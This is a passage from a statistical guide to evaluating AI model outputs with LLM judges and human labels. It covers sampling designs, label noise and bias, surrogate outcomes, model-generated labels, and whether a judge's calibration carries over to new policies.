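|---|---|---|
| Users who were satisfied | 1,200 (60%) | 1,400 (70%) |
| Share of satisfied users who rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of dissatisfied users who rate | 15% | 25% |
| Positive ratings | 60 of 180 (33%) | 70 of 220 (32%) |

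The new version is 10 points better but looks slightly worse. More users would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. The *CJE* documentation warns that hand-picked cases and voluntary ratings can reverse a comparison in this way, and says never to choose the labelled responses by hand.

When the selection rates are known, weighting each case by the inverse of its selection rate can undo the selection. The documentation gives the example of an archive that kept 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones by design, so each positive case gets a weight of 1/0.80 = 1.25 and each negative case a weight of 1/0.20 = 5. If the original data had 1,200 acceptable (positive) responses and 800 unacceptable (negative) ones, the archive holds 960 and 160, so 86% of its responses are acceptable. The weights restore the original totals, 960 × 1.25 = 1,200 and 160 × 5 = 800, and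 the correct share of 60%.

Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision is (Σw)²/Σw², which is 727 for the 1,120 labels in the archive. Incorrect weights also bias the estimate. If the archive had kept 25% of the negative cases, its 160 negatives would represent 640 responses, and the true share of positives would be 65% instead of 60%.

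### Verification bias

Medical researchers call a related problem *verification bias*. Doctors are more likely to order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients who screened positive. A study that includes only patients who had the definitive test therefore tends to overestimate the screening test's sensitivity and underestimate its specificity.

An expert who mostly reads the responses that the judge failed creates the same bias. Take the earlier pass/fail judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, and suppose the expert reads a random 10% of its passes and a random 50% of its fails. With an average draw, the counts are:

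| | All responses | Expert's sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, judge passes | 1,080 | 108 | 1,080 |
| Acceptable, judge fails | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Unacceptable, judge passes | 320 | 32 | 320 |
| Unacceptable, judge fails | 480 | 240 | 480 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Without weights, the judge seems good at catching bad responses and harsh on good ones, but it is actually poor at catching bad responses and lenient on good ones. Weighting each labelled pass by 10 and each labelled fail by 2 removes this bias. Specificity here corresponds to a medical test's sensitivity, because the condition being detected is an unacceptable response.

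This kind of selection doesn't change the calibration function, so estimating it requires no weights. In both the full data and the expert's sample, 77% of passed responses and 20% of failed ones are acceptable. The archive, like the earlier sample with equal numbers of good and bad responses, was selected by outcome. It gives the judge's error rates correctly without weights, but estimating a calibration function from it requires them.

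### Stratified sampling

*Stratified sampling* divides the responses into groups, or strata, and draws random labels within each. The evaluator computes a corrected mean for each stratum and averages these means, weighting each by its stratum's share of all responses. Grouping responses by the judge's score ensures that the labels cover the whole range of scores, which the *CJE* documentation recommends for a first batch.

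She can also use strata to label a larger share of the responses where the judge is less reliable. *Neyman allocation* gives each stratum a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its residuals. Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 responses answer routine questions, with a residual standard deviation of 0.13, and 400 answer medical questions, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The products are 208 and 120, so 63 of the 100 labels go to routine questions and 37 to medical ones.

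Splitting the 100 labels in proportion to size, 80 and 20, would contribute 0.0178 to the standard error. Neyman allocation lowers this to 0.0164, which proportional allocation would need 117 labels to match. The evaluator has to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot or from the judge's scores. If she gets them wrong, the estimate stays unbiased but may be less precise than with proportional allocation.

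### Active sampling

*Active sampling* gives each response i its own probability eᵢ of getting a label. The best eᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, the expected size of the judge's error on that response. The estimator is the general AIPW formula from earlier, which divides each residual by eᵢ.

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of ASI for Mean Estimation* tests active sampling on simulated pass/fail data with 4,400 cases, 200 labels and 1,000 repetitions. The confidence intervals contained the true mean about as often as claimed at every correlation from 0.1 to 0.9. The judge narrowed the intervals noticeably only above a correlation of about 0.4. At 0.9, matching their precision without the judge would take more than twice as many labels. The simulation supplied the true expected error for each case, which no real evaluator has. It compared estimates with and without the judge on the same actively chosen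 labels, so it doesn't show whether active sampling beats random sampling.

In practice, uᵢ often comes from the judge's stated confidence, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the judge in the last example is overconfident about medicine. Its confidence implies typical errors of 0.05 on medical questions and 0.20 on routine ones, but the actual errors are 0.30 and 0.13. Active sampling then gives the medical questions only about 6 of the 100 labels. The standard error from the residuals rises to 0.027, so the 100 labels give only as much precision as 43 randomly chosen ones. The estimate is still unbiased, but six labels may easily miss the judge's worst errors, and the reported interval will then be too narrow.

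A simple precaution is to choose half of the responses to label uniformly at random and half by confidence, basing the weights on each response's combined chance of selection. No label then counts more than twice as much as it would in a uniform draw. In the example, the 100 labels would be worth 78, so overconfidence would do much less damage.

### A test on agent safety

GLIDE's *Case Study* compares these designs on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 records of AI agents at work in five areas, such as finance and programming. Human experts had marked 52.5% of them as unsafe. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 65.5% and stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' labels. Each of 1,000 trials used a new random selection of 100 expert labels and hid the rest.

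| Method | How the 100 labels were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | none used | Intervals almost never contained the true rate |
| Labels alone | uniformly at random | Valid but widest intervals |
| Tuned correction | uniformly at random | Clearly narrower |
| Active sampling | by the judge's stated confidence | Slightly narrower again |
| Stratified, tuned correction | Neyman allocation across the five areas | Narrowest, worth 157 labels |

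The variance formula implies that the uniform draw with the tuned correction was equivalent to about 140 labels, so stratifying added the equivalent of roughly 17 more. Stratifying took almost no extra work, because the benchmark already recorded the area of each case.

Active sampling gained little, probably because the judge's stated confidence was a crude guide to its errors. The test converted a confidence of 10 to an uncertainty of 0.1 and a confidence of 5 to 0.6, which made a record with a confidence of 5 six times as likely to get a label. The judge's typical error may not differ by the same factor. An evaluator can check this by comparing the size of residuals across confidence levels in a pilot sample before using confidence to choose which responses to label.

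## Do the labels measure the outcome that matters?

In the running example, the corrected estimate is 0.693, with a 95% interval from 0.657 to 0.729. That interval is for the mean grade the expert would give if she read all of the policy's responses. If the company built the assistant to improve people's health, it cares about the grade only as a sign of better health.

Getting from the judge's score to health therefore takes two steps. Let Y be the expert's grade, as before, and let Y* be the benefit that the company really wants, measured on the same scale. Then

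E[Y*] = E[f(S)] + E[Y − f(S)] + E[Y* − Y]

The 2,000 scores estimate the first term and the 100 labels estimate the second. The data contain no information about the third, so anyone who reads the result as a measure of benefit assumes that the third term is zero.

Landesberg and Narayan explicitly assume that the labels measure the outcome that matters. Under their "Bridge Assumption", the expected label for any prompt and response equals the expected verdict of an idealised assessor who has deliberated fully. They call the choice of label a "governance question outside the statistical framework", which requires domain expertise and separate checks that the label measures what it should.

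Which outcome matters is also partly a question of values. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, face the same problem when deciding how much each item should count in a benchmark's total score. They call the welfare weights "a normative object" and base theirs on a survey of 1,500 workers, who said which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted to stay involved. By that standard, the mathematics benchmarks they examined ranked below others. A standard based on what scientists need might well reverse that ranking. They say that their criterion leaves out consumers, students and scientific users, among others.

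### Random noise in the grades

The bridge assumption allows noisy grades. An expert might give the same response 0.6 on Monday and 0.8 on Thursday. If such errors average to zero for every response, the mean grade is still unbiased.

The noise does lower the correlation between scores and grades. The *reliability* of the grades is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between responses, with the rest coming from noise. If the noise is unrelated to the judge's scores, then

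measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If a judge's true correlation is 0.70 and the grades have a reliability of 0.6, the measured correlation would be 0.70 × √0.6 = 0.54. This effect, called *attenuation*, makes a judge look worse than it is.

Noisy grades also widen the interval for the policy value. If the noise-free grades have a standard deviation of 0.25, the noisy ones have 0.32, and the standard error of the tuned correction rises from 0.018 to 0.027. The usual formula accounts for this increase without adjustment because the residuals include the noise.

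The evaluator can estimate reliability by having some responses graded twice, with the second grader unaware of the first grade, and computing the correlation between the two sets of grades. Dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates the true correlation. This estimate is imprecise in small samples. If 30 double-graded responses give a reliability of 0.6, its 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 0.79, so a measured correlation of 0.54 could correspond to a true correlation anywhere from 0.61 to 0.98, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the 0.54. The corrected correlation is the wrong one for planning a sample size, because the evaluator will be working with the noisy grades.

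For estimating the policy value itself, it is better to have the expert grade new responses than grade the same ones twice. With the noisy grades above, grading 100 responses once gives a standard error of 0.027, while grading 50 responses twice and averaging gives 0.033.

However, random errors don't always average out to zero. An expert making a pass/fail decision can be wrong in only one direction about any given response. Suppose 90% of responses are truly acceptable and she misclassifies a random 10% of each kind. She then accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of all responses, so her labels understate the policy value by 8 points even though she favors neither verdict. Graded scales have a milder version of this problem near their ends, because a perfect response can only be marked down.

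### Errors that do not average out

Suppose the expert likes flattery and grades flattering responses 0.15 higher than their real benefit warrants. If 40% of the policy's responses flatter the user, her mean grade is 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06 too high. A mean grade of 0.69 would then correspond to a mean benefit of 0.63.

The correction passes this error on in full, because it moves the judge's average towards the expert's. In the running example, the 95% interval would contain the true benefit in only about 9% of repeated studies. With 400 labels instead of 100, the interval would almost never contain it. The residuals wouldn't reveal the error, because they compare the judge's scores with the expert's grades and can all look fine when the grades are wrong.

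Double grading can't detect this kind of error if both graders share it. Two experts who both like flattery will agree more closely than two who differ about it, which raises the measured reliability.

A better measure of the benefit on a smaller sample can help. The evaluator might ask a panel of doctors, with access to the patients' records and plenty of time, to reassess a random 25 of the 100 graded responses. Suppose the panel's grades are 0.04 lower on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the mean difference is 0.15/√25 = 0.03, so the expert's bias could be anywhere from 0.02 too harsh to 0.10 too generous. Subtracting 0.04 from the estimate gives 0.653. If the two sources of error are unrelated, the standard error becomes √(0.018² + 0.03²) = 0.035, almost twice what it was. The larger standard error better reflects the uncertainty if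 the company wants to make a claim about benefit, though the result now depends on the panel being right.

An easier check is to edit the responses and see whether the grades change. The evaluator copies 50 responses, adds a flattering opening to each copy without changing anything else, and has different experts grade the originals and the copies. Any consistent difference in the grades is the effect of flattery. This check works only for biases that someone has thought to test for.

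### When competent raters disagree

Some disagreement reflects different views of what makes a good response, rather than noise or bias. One doctor may think that an assistant should always recommend seeing a physician, while another thinks this is unhelpful for a mild cold. There may be no correct grade in such cases. Taking a majority vote, as the HealthBench audit did, produces a usable label but hides how many votes were close.

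One option is to define the outcome as the mean grade over a stated population of raters, such as practising family doctors, in which case the raters are a sample too. Suppose doctors differ in how generously they grade, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between them, and four doctors grade 25 responses each. These differences contribute 0.08/√4 = 0.04 to the standard error, more than twice the standard error of 0.018 in the running example. Having the same four doctors grade more responses would not reduce this contribution. With a single expert, as in the running example, it would be 0.08, and we could not detect it from the data.

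The problem is harder when one rater finds several answers reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. It arises when an item lacks context or when the criterion is vague, as with "toxic" or "helpful". Most rating tasks still make raters pick one answer, which loses information. For example, two comments can get the same 50/50 split between "toxic" and "not toxic" for different reasons. For the first, half the raters are sure that it is toxic and half are sure that it isn't. For the second, every rater thinks both answers are defensible and picks one at random.

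Guerdan and colleagues describe this with two distributions. The first is the share of raters who consider each *set* of answers reasonable, and the second is the share who pick each answer when they must choose only one. A table of probabilities connects the two by giving the chance that a rater with a given set picks each answer in it. They prove that the forced ratings determine the first distribution only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it tells raters what to do when more than one answer seems right.

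Forcing a choice on unclear cases affects the choice of judge because people and models may break ties differently. In an invented example, 60 of 100 comments are clear and 40 could reasonably go either way. When forced to choose, people call the 40 unclear ones "not toxic".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear comments judged correctly, out of 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Unclear comments recognised as unclear, out of 40 | 40 | 40 |
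| Answer to unclear comments when forced | toxic | not toxic |
| Agreement with people, forced answers | 60% | 90% |
| Agreement with people, all reasonable answers | 100% | 90% |

B scores higher on forced answers because it breaks ties the way the raters do, although A interprets the comments more accurately. A's tie-breaking may even suit the user. For example, a moderation team that wants to remove any comment that could reasonably be read as toxic would prefer "toxic" for the unclear ones. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the judge should decide how to break ties, rather than leave it to the raters' habits.

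Their remedy is to ask both people and judges to mark every answer that could reasonably apply. For each item, the evaluator records the share of raters who included each answer. If 30% of raters accept only "toxic", 40% accept only "not toxic" and 30% accept both, the shares are 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.7 for "not toxic". The evaluator computes the same two shares for the judge from repeated runs, then scores the judge by the mean squared difference between its shares and the raters' shares. A simpler fix is to add a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

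Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen using forced ratings, where raters must pick a single answer, performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the proposed method, though the typical gap was smaller. An earlier version of the paper, with eight models, includes an example from a set of online comments rated for toxicity. Mistral Small ranked first when raters could mark several answers but seventh with forced ratings. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first with forced ratings, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's.

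The framework covers only tasks with a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't apply directly to grades between 0 and 1. An evaluator could adapt it by asking the expert for the lowest and highest grades she would defend for each response, then correcting the two averages separately. If the corrected averages were 0.62 and 0.76, how the expert interprets the grading criteria would matter more than the sampling error, which is about 0.036 either way.

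### Outcomes that arrive years later

Some benefits only appear long after the response. A company whose assistant advises people with high blood pressure may want to know how many have it under control a year later, but a grade given today is at best a forecast of that result.

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a way to make such forecasts in experiments:

1. Find an older data set that contains both early measures and the long-run outcome, and use it to fit a prediction of the outcome from the early measures. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
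2. Compute the index for everyone in the new experiment, where only the early measures are available so far.
3. Compare the mean index between the people who got the treatment and those who did not. The difference estimates the long-run effect.

For example, suppose older records show that 70% of patients who filled their prescription in the first month had their blood pressure under control after a year, compared with 40% of those who did not. In a new experiment, the assistant raises the share who fill it in the first month from 50% to 60%. The mean index rises from 0.55 to 0.58, so the estimated long-run effect is 3 percentage points.

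The method needs the treatment to be random, or as good as random. It also needs *surrogacy*, which means that once we know the early measures, also knowing who was treated doesn't help us predict the long-run outcome. Surrogacy fails if the assistant also reassures people so much that they skip their check-ups, and the index misses that harm. Finally, the older data and the new experiment have to be comparable, so that the same early measures lead to the same outcomes in both. Landesberg and Narayan, who borrow the idea for their calibration function, point out that the long-run outcome is often missing from the experiment, so we have to assume surrogacy and comparability there.

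Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of employment records. Using only the first year and a half of employment data, they could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the full data gave. The estimate is more precise because the index leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the training. But here the method was used to predict employment from earlier employment. An expert's grade of a conversation is much further removed from a patient's blood pressure a year later, so this result is only weak evidence that the method would work there.

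With one fixed policy and no comparison group, the company needs weaker assumptions. If last year's users had the same assistant, the company can fit the index on their data and apply it to this year's users without assuming surrogacy. It only has to assume that the relationship between the early measures and the outcomes hasn't changed, which it can check on a random sample of users once the year is over. Each user then provides one label, however many conversations they have.

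### Users who choose their own model

Real outcomes usually come from usage logs, and the people in those logs chose which system to use. In this invented example, half of all readers like concise summaries and half like detailed ones, and 80% of each model's users are people who prefer its style:

| | Concise model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating from readers who like concise summaries | 0.90 | 0.60 |
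| Mean rating from readers who like detailed summaries | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean rating if everyone used it | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean rating in the logs | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The logs are accurate for each model's current users, but they overestimate how well the models would do with all readers. They also show a difference between two models that are equally good on average.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine such a log with two other sources. One is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random and records the outcome. The other is a simulator that reruns each model on stored inputs. The experiment shows what outcome to expect for a given input and response, and the simulator shows which responses each model would produce. The value of model a for an input x is then

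value(x, a) = average of r(x, M) over the responses M that model a produces for x

where r(x, M) is the mean outcome in the experiment for that input and response. Averaging over inputs gives the model's overall value. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to determine this value. The log is not needed for that, but its size can make the estimate of r less noisy.

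The proof assumes that the simulator reproduces what the models would have written, that the experiment covers the same kinds of responses, and that its inputs represent the target population. It also assumes that the outcome means the same thing in the log and the experiment, and that a user's hidden traits affect the response only through the recorded input. The last condition fails when a conversation has several rounds, because an impatient user writes different follow-up questions and gets different answers. Continued benefit usually builds up over many conversations, so the theorem mostly doesn't cover it.

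Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log, in a partly simulated test and in two benchmarks with real summarisation and coding tasks. None was best in every case. The results depended mainly on how many randomised labels were available and how well patterns in the log matched the outcome of interest. Both benchmarks used one stored response per input and model, and the researchers created the "log" and the "experiment" by resampling. The benchmarks therefore test the estimators but provide no evidence that the assumptions hold for real users.

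Randomisation also doesn't justify the bridge assumption. If the recorded outcome is a user's rating and users like flattery, even a perfectly randomised experiment measures how much users like each model, including how much they like its flattery.

### Labels from another model

Many evaluators get their labels from a stronger language model, such as GPT-5 in the Arena experiment. Landesberg and Narayan note that in production the labels would typically come from people or from business results. A model is cheaper and can label everything, but it may make the same mistakes as the judge, and the evaluation would then count those mistakes as correct judgments.

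Suppose an expert would accept 60 of 100 responses. Of the 40 bad ones, 20 cite convincing but invented sources. Both the judge and the stronger model pass these 20 and fail the other 20. They agree on all 100 responses, so the judge's measured specificity is 1, although its real specificity is 0.50. Every residual is zero, so the corrected estimate is still 80%, when the expert would accept only 60%.

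Errors that two models share raise the correlation between their scores, whereas random noise lowers it. Suppose real quality accounts for 50% of the variance in the scores of both the judge and a second model, a shared bias toward confident prose accounts for 30%, and separate noise in each accounts for 20%. Their scores have a correlation of 0.80, but the judge's correlation with real quality is only 0.71. If all the error were independent, the two models' scores would have a correlation of 0.50, which would understate the judge's correlation with real quality. A high correlation between two models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of their error they share.

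Model-made labels can be noisy as well. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language models often give the same text different scores on different runs, and that in the worst case the scores are almost arbitrary. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. If one run has a reliability of 0.6, the mean of five has a reliability of 0.88. But the average only gets closer to the model's typical score, which still includes its consistent errors. Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated scores more alike without making them more accurate.

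Labels that don't come from a model can expose errors that two models would share. In a coding experiment by Landesberg and Narayan, the labels came from running unit tests on the code. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065, so its calibrated scores were too high on average. Had GPT-4o-mini also supplied the labels, its bias toward its own work would have affected both the scores and the labels, and the residuals could not have shown it.

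A strong model's scores are still useful if the evaluator treats them as predictions. The model can score all 2,000 responses as a second, better judge, while human experts grade a random 100 of them. The residuals are the differences between the experts' grades and the model's scores on those 100 responses. The correction uses them to remove the model's average error relative to the experts, whether or not the first judge makes the same error.

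## Does the result carry over to another policy?

The 100 labels in the running example describe one policy. Suppose the company rewrites the system prompt to make the assistant warmer, collects new responses to the same 2,000 questions, and scores them with the same judge. The average score rises. Reusing the old labels would save money, but they only show what a given score meant for responses in the old style.

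Landesberg and Narayan stress that the result can fail to carry over even if the questions stay the same, because a new policy writes different kinds of responses and the judge's error can depend on the kind of response. If the judge scores warm responses too high and a new prompt produces more of them, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a lower mean grade under the new prompt than under the old one. This change can't be detected from the old labels if few of them are for warm responses.

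### The surrogate paradox

In medical statistics, a *surrogate* is a cheap or early measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest. The *surrogate paradox* occurs when a change improves the surrogate and makes the outcome worse, even though the two are positively correlated. In this invented case, the warm prompt produces more high-scoring responses, but they are less useful than their scores suggest:

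| Judge score | Share of responses, old prompt | Mean grade, old prompt | Share of responses, warm prompt | Mean grade, warm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 20% | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.7 | 30% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.9 | 50% | 0.7 |
| All | 100% | 0.64 | 100% | 0.56 |

The mean score rises from 0.64 to 0.76 while the mean grade falls from 0.64 to 0.56. Under either prompt, higher scores go with higher grades. If every response has the mean grade shown, the correlation is 1 within each policy and 0.82 when the two sets are pooled in equal numbers. A high correlation on the old policy therefore does not prevent this error.

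### Prentice's criterion and transport

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can replace the real outcome in a clinical trial. For a judge, this criterion is the same as the surrogacy condition from the surrogate index. It requires that, among responses with the same score, knowing which policy wrote a response doesn't help predict its outcome. If the calibration also uses response length, this must hold among responses with the same score and length. The data in the table don't meet the criterion, because responses that score 0.7 have a mean grade of 0.7 under one prompt and 0.5 under the other.

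A company that only wants the new policy's mean can manage with less. For any function f, each outcome equals its prediction plus its residual, Y = f(S) + (Y − f(S)). Averaging both sides over the new policy's responses gives

V(π′) = E[f(S)] + E[Y − f(S)]

where π′ is the new policy. Its true mean minus its calibrated mean is therefore exactly its mean residual, however good or bad the judge is. *Transport* is the condition that this mean residual is zero. In the table, the old prompt's calibration function is f(S) = S, so the warm prompt's calibrated mean is 0.76. Its mean residual is −0.20, and 0.76 − 0.20 gives the true mean of 0.56. Fitting f sets the mean residual to zero only on the labelled policy.

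Transport can hold even when Prentice's criterion fails. Suppose the warm prompt's mean grades were 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 instead. The residuals would be +0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, and with half of the responses in the top group, they would average to zero. The calibrated mean of 0.76 would therefore be correct even though the calibration function would be wrong at every score.

### A fair judge can fail too

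Calibration can also fail to carry over to a new policy when the judge has no preference for any style. In the running example, scores and grades have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.70. Suppose a new policy's grades are all 0.10 lower, and the judge scores responses of any given quality as before. Scores change by 0.7 times as much as grades on average, so the mean score falls by 0.07. The calibration line also has a slope of 0.7, so the calibrated mean falls by 0.049. The mean residual is therefore −0.051, which means the calibrated mean misses about half of the decline in grades.

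Reusing a calibration pulls the estimate for a new policy towards the old policy's value. The calibrated average shows only a share r² of the real difference between the two policies, which would be 15% with a correlation r of 0.39. The same shrinkage occurs when a labelled sample has the wrong share of acceptable responses.

A judge can pass a test of transport without predicting outcomes well. For example, a judge that gives every response the same score passes whenever the two policies are equally good.

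### The test and the Arena results

To test transport, the evaluator needs some labels from the new policy:

1. Draw a random sample of the new policy's responses and have the expert grade them.
2. Subtract the prediction of the old calibration function from each grade.
3. Test whether the mean of these residuals differs from zero, using a one-sample t test.
4. If several policies are under test, use a stricter significance level to limit false alarms.

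Landesberg and Narayan ran this test on the four Arena policies whose scores were converted using the base policy's calibration, at a significance level of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The clone, the larger model and the parallel-universe prompt passed. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31 (p < 0.001), so its calibrated scores were far too high on GPT-5's scale.

The paper gives this policy a "corrected" value of about 0.48, compared with roughly 0.75 for the others, but 0.48 is probably the value before the correction. If it already included the −0.31 correction, the calibrated value would have been 0.79 and the method would have ranked the worst policy first, which the reported ranking accuracy rules out. The policy's true mean was therefore probably closer to 0.17.

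These results are reassuring about small policy changes and show that the test catches an extreme one, but they give little information about changes in between. The three policies that passed had about the same quality as the base policy, which makes transport easy. The one that failed was so far off that ten labels would usually have been enough to detect the problem.

When a policy fails, the evaluator can correct the mean by adding the mean residual to the calibrated average. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to withhold the policy's level by default and recalibrate with that policy's own labels, because the simple correction leaves errors at particular scores. The simple correction is still sound for estimating the policy value alone if the new labels are a random sample. It is the same residual correction as before, applied to the new policy's labels, and it doesn't require transport.

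### A model that judges its own programs

The coding experiment by Landesberg and Narayan used 257 short programming problems from a benchmark called MBPP. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each program would pass its unit tests, and the researchers fitted the calibration to programs that GPT-4o wrote with a standard prompt. The last column adds the size of the residual back to the true pass rate:

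| Policy | True pass rate | Transport test | Mean residual | Implied calibrated pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | 87.4% | supplied the calibration | | |
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | passed | | |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | passed | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | failed (p = 0.006) | −0.065 | 87.4% |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | failed (p < 0.001) | −0.280 | 84.0% |

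The researchers attribute GPT-4o-mini's failure to the fact that it judged its own work, and they advise against self-judging without a transport test. A preference for its own style is plausible, but the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the judge can't tell the two models' programs apart. GPT-4o-mini's programs passed 6.5 percentage points less often than GPT-4o's, and the residual is −0.065, so the calibrated pass rate was about the same for both models. We would expect that from any judge that can't tell the programs apart, even if it had written neither set.

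The buggy policy's results support this reading. Its true pass rate was 31 points below the standard prompt's, but its calibrated rate was only about 3 points below. The paper also reports a Youden's J of only 0.05 on code correctness. Part of the buggy policy's error arose because 31% of its programs scored below the standard prompt's tenth percentile, at the edge of the calibration function, where labels were sparse. Isolating self-preference would require scoring the same programs with a second judge, or scoring programs of similar quality from another model.

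The size of the self-judging error is also uncertain. A p-value of 0.006 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.11 to −0.02.

### How much a pass is worth

A test with few labels will often miss a real shift. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the number of labels needed to detect a given shift with 80% power, meaning in 80% of repeated audits, is approximately

labels = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / shift]²

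The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A shift of 0.05 takes about 125 labels. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 per policy:

| Labels from the new policy | Shift detected with 80% power | Chance of missing a shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.125 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.08 | 58% |
| 125 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 200 | 0.04 | 6% |

At the stricter level of 0.0125, detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 178 labels instead of 125.

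The table treats the calibration function as exact. That is fine if the evaluator only wants to know whether this fitted function gives the right mean for the new policy. To find out whether the relation between score and outcome has itself changed, she must also allow for error in the old fit, as Landesberg and Narayan recommend. With 100 calibration labels, the old fit has a standard error of about 0.02. This lowers a 125-label audit's power to detect a shift of 0.05 from 80% to 46%, and even unlimited audit labels would only raise it to about 71%.

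The paper's rule is to reuse the calibration if the test passes. Used alone, this rule creates an incentive for small audits, because a biased calibration is more likely to pass when there are fewer labels. The current *CJE* software has an optional audit on held-out labels that can return PASS, FAIL, INCONCLUSIVE or NOT_GRADED. Without audit labels, the status is NOT_CHECKED.

An evaluator can separate a pass from an inconclusive result by deciding in advance how large an error she can tolerate. Suppose she chooses 0.05. The calibration passes if the whole 95% interval for the mean residual lies between −0.05 and 0.05, fails if the whole interval lies outside that range, and is otherwise inconclusive. With a residual standard deviation of 0.2, the two approaches can disagree:

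| Labels | Mean residual | 95% interval | Test against zero | With a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.04 | −0.095 to 0.015 | passes | inconclusive |
| 200 | −0.01 | −0.038 to 0.018 | passes | passes |
| 200 | −0.08 | −0.108 to −0.052 | fails | fails |
| 2,000 | −0.02 | −0.029 to −0.011 | fails | passes |

With 50 labels, the interval is wider than the tolerated range, so no result could pass. If the true shift is zero, the evaluator needs about 168 labels for an 80% chance of passing.

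Even a convincing pass shows only that the mean residual across all questions is close to zero. Suppose 60% of the questions are routine, with a mean residual of +0.04, and 40% are medical, with a mean residual of −0.06. The overall mean is zero, so the policy passes even though the calibrated scores for its medical advice are too high on average. Landesberg and Narayan suggest separate tests for important subgroups. Each test needs its own labels, about 125 per group to detect a shift of 0.05.

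### Ranking policies

A calibration that is wrong about two policies can still rank them correctly if its errors are similar for both. The order reverses only if the difference between their mean residuals exceeds the true gap, and that difference can be small. In the introductory example in the *CJE* documentation, the candidate policy, which has no labels, leads the current one by 0.038, with an interval from −0.027 to 0.102. The software reports that a calibration error of 0.038 against the candidate would erase the lead. With a residual standard deviation of 0.2, detecting an error of that size with 80% power would take about 220 labels.

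In Landesberg and Narayan's Arena experiment, calibration with response length ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly in the headline setting and 94% on average. It picked the best of the five policies 89.5% of the time on average, compared with 79.6% for raw scores.

Five policies form only ten pairs, four of which include the unhelpful policy. If the method always ordered these four correctly, an average of 94% means it ordered about 91% of the other six correctly. One of the six compares the base policy with its clone, which do not really differ. The 94% therefore overstates how often the method would choose correctly between two serious candidates of similar quality.

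### Reweighting old responses

All these results use fresh responses from each new policy. An evaluator who has only the old policy's logs might try to reweight the logged responses instead. *Importance sampling* weights each response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

For example, suppose a question has two possible responses, A and B. The old policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the new one gives A 20% and B 80%. Each logged A gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22, and each logged B gets 0.8/0.1 = 8. If A's grade is 0.5 and B's is 0.9, then 90 As and 10 Bs give a weighted mean of 0.82, which is the correct mean for the new policy. But the ten Bs have 80% of the total weight, so the effective sample size (the approximate number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision) is only about 16 out of 100. If the old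 policy had never produced B, no weights could recover its grade.

Real responses contain hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words), and a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the new policy made each of 200 tokens just 3% less likely, the response's weight would be 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.002. For the larger Llama model in the Arena experiment, the raw weights spanned about 130 orders of magnitude. For every policy except the clone, the effective sample size was below 1% of the number of responses.

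Landesberg and Narayan tried to stabilise the weights by smoothing them as a function of the judge score. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 99%, and they expected it to improve the rankings. The method still ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

The effective sample size measures only how even the weights are. Giving every response a weight of 1 yields an effective sample size of 100%, but the new policy's estimate is then just the old policy's average. Something close to this probably happened here. The stabilised method had a typical error of only 0.025 in the policies' values, nearly as small as the 0.022 for calibrated fresh responses, but these figures leave out the unhelpful policy. The remaining policies had values close to the base policy's. Using the base average as the estimate for all of them would therefore be fairly accurate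 but useless for ranking them.

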